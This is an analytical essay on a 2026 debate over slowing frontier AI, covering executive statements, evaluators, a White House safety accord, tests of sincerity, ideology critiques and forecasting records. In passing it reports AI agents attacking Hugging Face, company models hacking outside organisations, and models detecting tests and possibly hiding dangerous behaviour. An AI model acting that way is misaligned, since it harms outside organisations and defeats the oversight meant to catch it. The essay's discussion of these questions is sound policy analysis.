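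Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the exemption from competition law. He called the plan "a cartel by any other name" and asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should write the rules for everyone. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which the OpenAI agents had attacked, also said that a handful of laboratories could not solve AI safety behind closed doors. But he did not reject the evaluators, and he asked for Hugging Face to take part in Anthropic's programme. The cartel objection is serious for limits that the companies would agree among themselves, but it has less force against inspections that a government imposes on all of them.

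Trump's objection was mainly about winning. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually seek regulation because it benefits them. That would explain why executives ask for rules, but rules that help a company can also make the public safer.

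China was equally dismissive. The *Global Times*, which the Chinese Communist Party controls, accused Washington of using "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to hold China back (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion. He wanted the two countries to cooperate on safety, but also wanted the United States to widen its lead by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on American ones.

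The New Indian Express tests this combination against a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four situations, the leader slows down while the follower sprints to overtake it. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes the follower stop sprinting, but cutting its supply of chips does not. Amodei devoted three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information about incidents with Beijing. If the model is right, he should have given more space to sharing information than to chips, although chip controls could still gain time. Amodei later applauded the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, a small step by the two governments towards sharing information.

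### Who watches the evaluators?

Dave Karpf, who opposes self-regulation by the industry, doubts that embedded evaluators would achieve much, though he thinks Amodei is sincere. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who depend on a company for access and earn a fraction of what its employees earn may end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

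Karpf is a little unfair to Amodei, who had asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory. But the first results support Karpf's worry about dependence. Anthropic has promised six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like" access. In a separate project, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and reported on 5 November that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report on the grounds that it could help competitors.

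METR's finding supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down, but outsiders cannot check it. Because the finding helped his argument, we don't yet know what would happen if METR wanted to publish something that embarrassed Anthropic.

### An accelerationist case for pacing

Some of the support came from people who want AI to arrive quickly. The writer Venkatesh Rao published a defence of pacing ten days after Amodei's essay. His motto that slow AI is smooth AI adapts a military saying that people who hurry make mistakes and finish later.

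The idea can be made more exact. Suppose that pacing delays advanced AI by *d* months, and that a serious accident would lead governments to halt development for *D* months. Someone who cares only about speed should still support pacing if it lowers the probability of such an accident by more than

*d* / *D*

If pacing delays development by six months and an accident would bring a five-year ban, pacing is worthwhile when it makes the accident at least ten percentage points less likely. Gene therapy had a similar setback after 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in an American trial in 1999. Regulators stopped several studies, investors left, and the field took about a decade to recover.

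Haste has already caused AI companies some delay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. But the argument works only if governments would respond to an accident with a long halt. An accelerationist who expects rivalry with China to prevent such a halt has little reason to accept the argument.

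### The White House "constitution"

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House for what he called a "morally binding" agreement on safety. Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nadella attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

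The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked. They also agreed to use an outside auditor and to put a board committee in charge of the whole system. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though its measures could later become law.

The document places no limit on the speed of development, which helps explain why people who had disagreed about slowing down could all sign it. Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks was satisfied and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The same day, Trump promised not to stifle the technology and ordered government agencies to call it "Super Intelligence".

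Amodei had therefore won a weaker version of his first step. Even Meta and Nvidia had now publicly promised an outside auditor, but the accord did not adopt his proposal to limit the rate of progress.

### Were the executives sincere?

People can praise safety for many reasons, so words alone tell us little about sincerity. Costly actions tell us more, but only if a worried executive would be more likely to take them than a purely self-interested one. The odds that an executive is sincere should change as follows:

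odds afterwards = odds before × P(action if sincere) / P(action if self-interested)

Suppose, hypothetically, that every worried executive and 80% of self-interested ones would endorse Amodei's essay. An endorsement would then multiply the odds that an executive is worried rather than self-interested by only 1.25. If 60% of worried executives but only 20% of self-interested ones would accept an expensive delay, accepting one would triple those odds.

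A slowdown could benefit AI companies in several ways. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that training new models costs billions of dollars while most business customers barely use the best existing ones. A pause would let the companies earn more from what they already sell as they prepare to go public. It could also bring rules that hurt their cheaper Chinese and open competitors. Thompson (2026) writes in *Frontier Overhangs* that the call for pacing may be both sincere and strategically useful to the leading laboratories.

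Karpf proposed a harder test when he wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most ever raised in a public offering. Altman, whom Karpf trusts much less, did postpone OpenAI's offering, saying that the company first had to be able to "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the postponement may have cost it little.

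On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Anthropic would also try a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable.

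Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't verify the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the documents it filed for its share offering in October. That earlier disclosure makes the November announcement less of a sacrifice than it seemed, but also makes the delay more believable, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so we can't tell how investors judged the delay.

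The delay probably improved safety very little, because in the AI Futures Project's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The 14-day wait received less attention but could matter more. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, fully automated AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later.

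Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a later product can lose customers even if research hardly slows. But if research hardly slows, the delay is a smaller sacrifice than losing six weeks of progress, and so weaker evidence of sincerity. Anthropic had already made a larger sacrifice. Amodei says that it held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

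The laws he wants are harder to explain by self-interest. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, government testing and embedded evaluators, and would let regulators stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or using it internally. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. He would mostly let states pass stricter laws, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness, according to passages Zvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An executive who only wanted protection from rivals and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either provision.

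However, a waiting period for every American company would leave Anthropic's lead over the others roughly intact. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he thinks AI can be built safely, and promises to stop if he comes to believe otherwise. The evidence so far suggests that he is worried and also wants Anthropic to win, but it does not show whether he would choose safety if that required the company to fall far behind.

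### How far did status carry the argument?

Amodei and his allies got the attention of most Americans, but polls show little sign that they changed many minds about the pace of AI. The agreement among executives is also weak evidence that anyone was persuaded, because Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, Hassabis had already said he would support a pause under the right conditions, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks.

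In Washington, the executives got a voluntary promise about auditing but no limit on the speed of AI development. Technology leaders had been more successful when they asked for something Trump was already inclined to give, such as an order against state AI laws. Their status seems to have helped them reach the president but not change his mind about a race he wanted to win. Arguing against their apparent interest did not make the executives credible to Sacks or Vance, who looked for a hidden interest.

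The episode is also evidence against a simple link between technological optimism and opposition to slowing AI, because Amodei, Hassabis and Nadella all expect AI to bring great benefits. They disagreed with Trump and Sacks mainly about how dangerous AI had become and how to respond. But company executives are unusual and have private knowledge of their own systems, so optimism could still make other people less willing to slow down.

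We also cannot separate the effect of Amodei's fame from the effect of the hacking incidents. Between the employees' letter and his essay, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, and Google made a similar disclosure eleven days before the White House meeting. Trump might have wanted a safety agreement after these incidents even if Amodei had written nothing, and he might have ignored the essay if the incidents had not happened.

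## Does explaining a belief as ideology count against it?

When AI company leaders called for slower development in September 2026, their opponents responded partly by questioning their motives. Critics of techno-optimism do much the same when they call it the ideology of people who own AI companies. These explanations of why people hold a belief can be correct whether or not the belief is true. Judging a belief false because of its origin is a mistake that philosophers call the "genetic fallacy." The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was a poor reason to believe benzene had that structure, but later experiments showed that he was right.

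The origin of a belief does matter in some cases. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns they took it should stop trusting the belief, because they would hold it whoever had won. But they should not conclude that Napoleon lost without checking. A debunking argument therefore works when the causes of a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true. Even then, it removes a reason for the belief without giving a reason to think the opposite.

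### Would contrary evidence have changed their minds?

We can ask whether a person would have changed their mind if the evidence had gone against their belief, even though we can't rerun their life to see what else they might have believed.

Geoffrey Hinton has changed his mind about radiologists. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said he had based his picture of the whole profession on one former student, who did not much like people and spent his time interpreting scans. He would have had the same picture whatever other radiologists did, so its origin was a good reason to doubt his forecast even before it failed. He also overlooked that hospitals order more scans when each one costs less. Townhall, a conservative outlet, treats his mistake as a warning against heavy-handed rules for AI. It is equally a reason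 to doubt confident promises about what AI will do for patients, since those also depend on how hospitals work.

Marc Andreessen's claim that it is a category error to think AI will decide to kill people does worse on this test. If the idea of AI deciding to kill people makes no sense, nothing an AI does could count as evidence for it. But Andreessen also defended his claim by saying that people write and control the code, and evidence can bear on that. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents should make anyone who follows the evidence less sure of human control, though it does not show that AI will kill anyone. It would be harder to attribute Andreessen's confidence to his investments if he said what would change his mind.

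Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would probably kill everyone has a similar weakness. He once passed the test at some cost, when he gave up the goal for which he had co-founded an institute. But people who share his fear often treat a model's bad behaviour as a sign of danger and its good behaviour as a sign that it may be hiding something. Models do sometimes detect that they are being tested, so the suspicion is reasonable. It still has to obey a rule of probability that Yudkowsky himself explained in a 2007 essay. If *H* is the claim that a model is dangerous and *E* is the event that it misbehaves in a test, then

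P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* | not *E*)

Today's probability is an average of what we would believe after each result. If misbehaviour would raise it, good behaviour has to lower it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a model a 50% chance of being dangerous. They expect a dangerous model to misbehave in 40% of tests and a safe one in 10%. Misbehaviour in a test should then raise their estimate to 80%, and good behaviour should lower it to 40%. If they instead expected a dangerous model to hide so well that it misbehaved in only 12% of tests, neither result should change their estimate much.

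The test misses some cases, because people who follow the evidence carefully can still end up in a group whose agreement is weak evidence that it is right. Suppose 1,000 engineers study AI and honestly reach different conclusions, and then the most hopeful start AI companies while the most worried become safety researchers. Each group will be nearly unanimous, but only because its members chose their work based on what they already believed about AI.

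### Do both sides share the same roots?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use the same group of ideologies to explain both AI's promoters and the people who fear it will cause human extinction. They call the group TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform human life, cosmists hope to spread minds through space, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, the ideals behind much of the drive for human-level AI go back to Anglo-American eugenics.

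There is some history behind this, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In Gebru and Torres's account, accelerationists and people who fear extinction both imagine a utopia built by AI and disagree mainly about how likely AI is to go wrong. Torres (2023) notes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen's Twitter profile once included the word "TESCREAList", though he may have been joking.

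The political theorist Schwarz, in *Conjuring the End*, also calls the two camps sides of the same coin. She argues that stories of doom and salvation both raise the value of AI companies, because investors pay more for a technology that will decide humanity's fate. This explanation fits investors much better than it fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which sells no AI and wants to forbid the largest training runs.

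The main reply is that the acronym groups together people who do not share the beliefs it names. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* points out that an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan wrote it for a magazine with ties to effective altruism, but the point is easy to check by asking effective altruists. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Others call the thesis a conspiracy theory or object that it leaves out much of AI's history.

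Explaining the fear of losing control as a product of movements such as extropianism or effective altruism leaves out people who held it earlier. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more capable. Neither movement existed until decades later. If people outside the movements reached the same worry by their own reasoning, membership cannot be its only cause.

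Even a complete history of the beliefs would not refute them. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists of every political view still use. The same reasoning applies to the TESCREAL thesis. Its authors coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* That may explain why they noticed eugenics, but it does not show that their thesis is wrong.

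Gebru and Torres also have an argument that does not depend on where anyone's beliefs came from. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it has to carry, but nobody can list the conditions under which a system meant to do everything has to work, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres prefer AI systems with specific uses. Their argument gives even someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense a reason to hold back the most general systems.

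### AI safety as a community

Critics who study the culture of AI's promoters should also study the culture of those who warn about AI. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The community maintains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The researchers imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career based on advice there and ends up building language models at a company. By then the student has found friends, a job and things to read through people who take the danger for granted.

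Money helped this community grow. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, committed large sums to related causes in 2022 through his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt that year. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups. One rich donor's beliefs therefore explain less of the field than they used to, although start-ups that sell safety products also have a reason to want customers to worry.

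Ahmed and colleagues think people need to understand this culture to evaluate the community's claims. One way it matters is in counting opinions. If *n* people are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average opinion is only as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to about five. The 0.2 is invented, but the lesson is that a thousand signatures from people who read the same forums are worth much less than a thousand separate judgments. The same is true of founders who listen to the same podcasts and invest in one another's companies. Ahmed and colleagues did not study those founders, so we cannot say which community is more closed.

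Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. A field that starts outside universities can pursue unfashionable ideas, but it may have fewer people whose job is to find its mistakes.

### When alarm works as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularized the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as threats. If a social media company tells advertisers it can control what people want, critics may warn that it controls people's minds, when it would be better to ask whether its advertisements work at all. Warnings that AI could overpower humanity can similarly serve as advertising for AI.

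The psychologist Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI ended up speeding it up, by giving AI companies free publicity and convincing the White House that language models were essential to national survival. Sam Altman made a similar point in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky may have done more than anyone to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI, partly by helping DeepMind get funding.

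A warning can have this effect and still be true. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. He was right, and the letter helped to start the American effort to build them. Criti-hype is therefore a good reason to warn people carefully and to discount warnings from companies that profit from them, but it is not a reason to think the technology is harmless.

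Marcus also claims that forecasts of imminent human-level AI were wildly wrong. This is a factual claim, so studying motives cannot settle it.

### What the two sides disagree about

If the two sides simply wanted different things, more evidence would do little to bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out whether this is so, using almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two AI models independently broke each guest's arguments about AI's risks and effects into separate claims, including those the guest left unsaid, and a third model settled the final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most resting on four to seven claims.

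Koçak and colleagues then used the models to pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and look for conflicts between them. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if another were settled. The table compares how often each kind of claim caused a root disagreement with how common that kind of claim was in the arguments.

| Kind of claim | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Extinction: share of claims | Jobs: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of claims |
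|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 29% | 38% | 29% |
| What will happen | 26% | 11% | 48% | 19% |
| What is or was the case | 19% | 39% | 8% | 34% |
| What is good or bad | 11% | 17% | 7% | 16% |

The guests mostly disagreed about the future and about how AI would have its effects. They disagreed about present facts and values less often than expected from the number of such claims they made. Optimists and pessimists also relied on a similar mix of claims when they discussed the same topic, so neither side can dismiss the other's view as based only on feelings.

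Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, and he thinks good AI systems will block bad ones much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require software that stays free of errors for a century or more while it rewrites itself.

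Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but deciding why two arguments conflict is harder. The guests are also an unusual group, chosen by one host. In an earlier project, other researchers brought opposing experts together for months and also traced the disagreement mainly to differing views about causes and forecasts. The experts' views hardly converged, so a dispute that evidence could settle in principle may still last a long time.

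These results do not rule out ideology as an explanation. An investor may want exactly what a safety researcher wants and still find gradual progress easier to believe in because it suits her. Koçak and colleagues say they cannot tell why their speakers believed what they did. They studied arguments about how dangerous AI is, but values matter more in deciding whether to slow it. Two people who agree on the risk can still disagree about how many cures to give up for the sake of future generations.

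### Who predicted AI progress best?

Since much of the disagreement is about the future, the accuracy of past forecasts is a better guide than motives. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit close to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and then just slightly. Advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

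AI improved at mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

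Company leaders had an incentive to forecast rapid progress whether or not it was coming, so a debunking argument works against their forecasts. Outsiders who had no other evidence were right to give the forecasts little weight. But those who concluded from these incentives that progress would be slow committed the genetic fallacy, and they turned out to be wrong.

A good record of predicting AI's capabilities is much weaker evidence that someone is right about its benefits. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who expected AI to improve very fast were right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd agrees that there have been no large effects on output or employment so far, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. Hinton's mistake about radiologists shows that AI can become more capable without having the expected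 effects. Regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, by his count, but demand for radiologists has grown.

AI may perform differently at work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than popular forecasts imply. The length of the tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

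Capability forecasts are even weaker evidence about safety. A company leader can be right that a model will soon do most office work and wrong that the company can control it, because building a capable system and controlling it are different problems. People can check a forecast of test results within months, but nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction. If anything, the leaders' success makes safety more urgent, since powerful systems came sooner than almost everyone had planned.

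### Does a modest optimism favour slowing?

John Danaher doubts that the strongest forms of techno-optimism can survive criticism. He says an optimist needs a standard of what is good, a view of the facts or the likely future, a judgment that the good outweighs the bad by that standard, and a reason to give technology much of the credit. Critics can attack each part, arguing for example that people may get used to every improvement and want more, that growth may exhaust the planet's resources, or that technology may not be enough without good institutions.

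Danaher thinks a modest optimism can meet these objections if it rests on what people can achieve together. Pérez-Urbina similarly distinguishes a self-critical "benign techno-optimism" from uncritical faith in technology.

This kind of hope can help bring about the hoped-for outcome. William James, an American philosopher, described a climber who can escape from a mountain only by jumping a gap, and who is more likely to succeed if he believes he can. The fact that he believes this because he needs to would not count against the belief. But the belief helps only if the gap is narrow enough to jump, and a confident climber may still wait for a rope if one is coming.

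Modest optimism is therefore compatible with slowing AI, and whether it favours a slowdown depends on how quickly people can build the institutions. Suppose dangerous systems are three years away and a reliable inspection system would take four years to set up. A one-year delay would allow the inspection system to be ready in time, as long as work on it continued. If setting it up took only two years, the same delay would postpone AI's benefits without making inspection any more likely to be ready.

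A modest optimist can oppose slowing AI for good reasons, for example that a badly designed pause would concentrate power or weaken the countries most willing to regulate it. But they cannot claim that technology will turn out well if everyone leaves it alone, because that is the strong optimism Danaher gave up. Todd's results suggest that legislators who planned around what most experts expected in 2024 have less time than they thought, and new agencies and treaties usually take years to set up. On that evidence, modest optimism supports slowing development of the most capable systems more than it supports opposing a slowdown, but only if people use the extra time to build those institutions.
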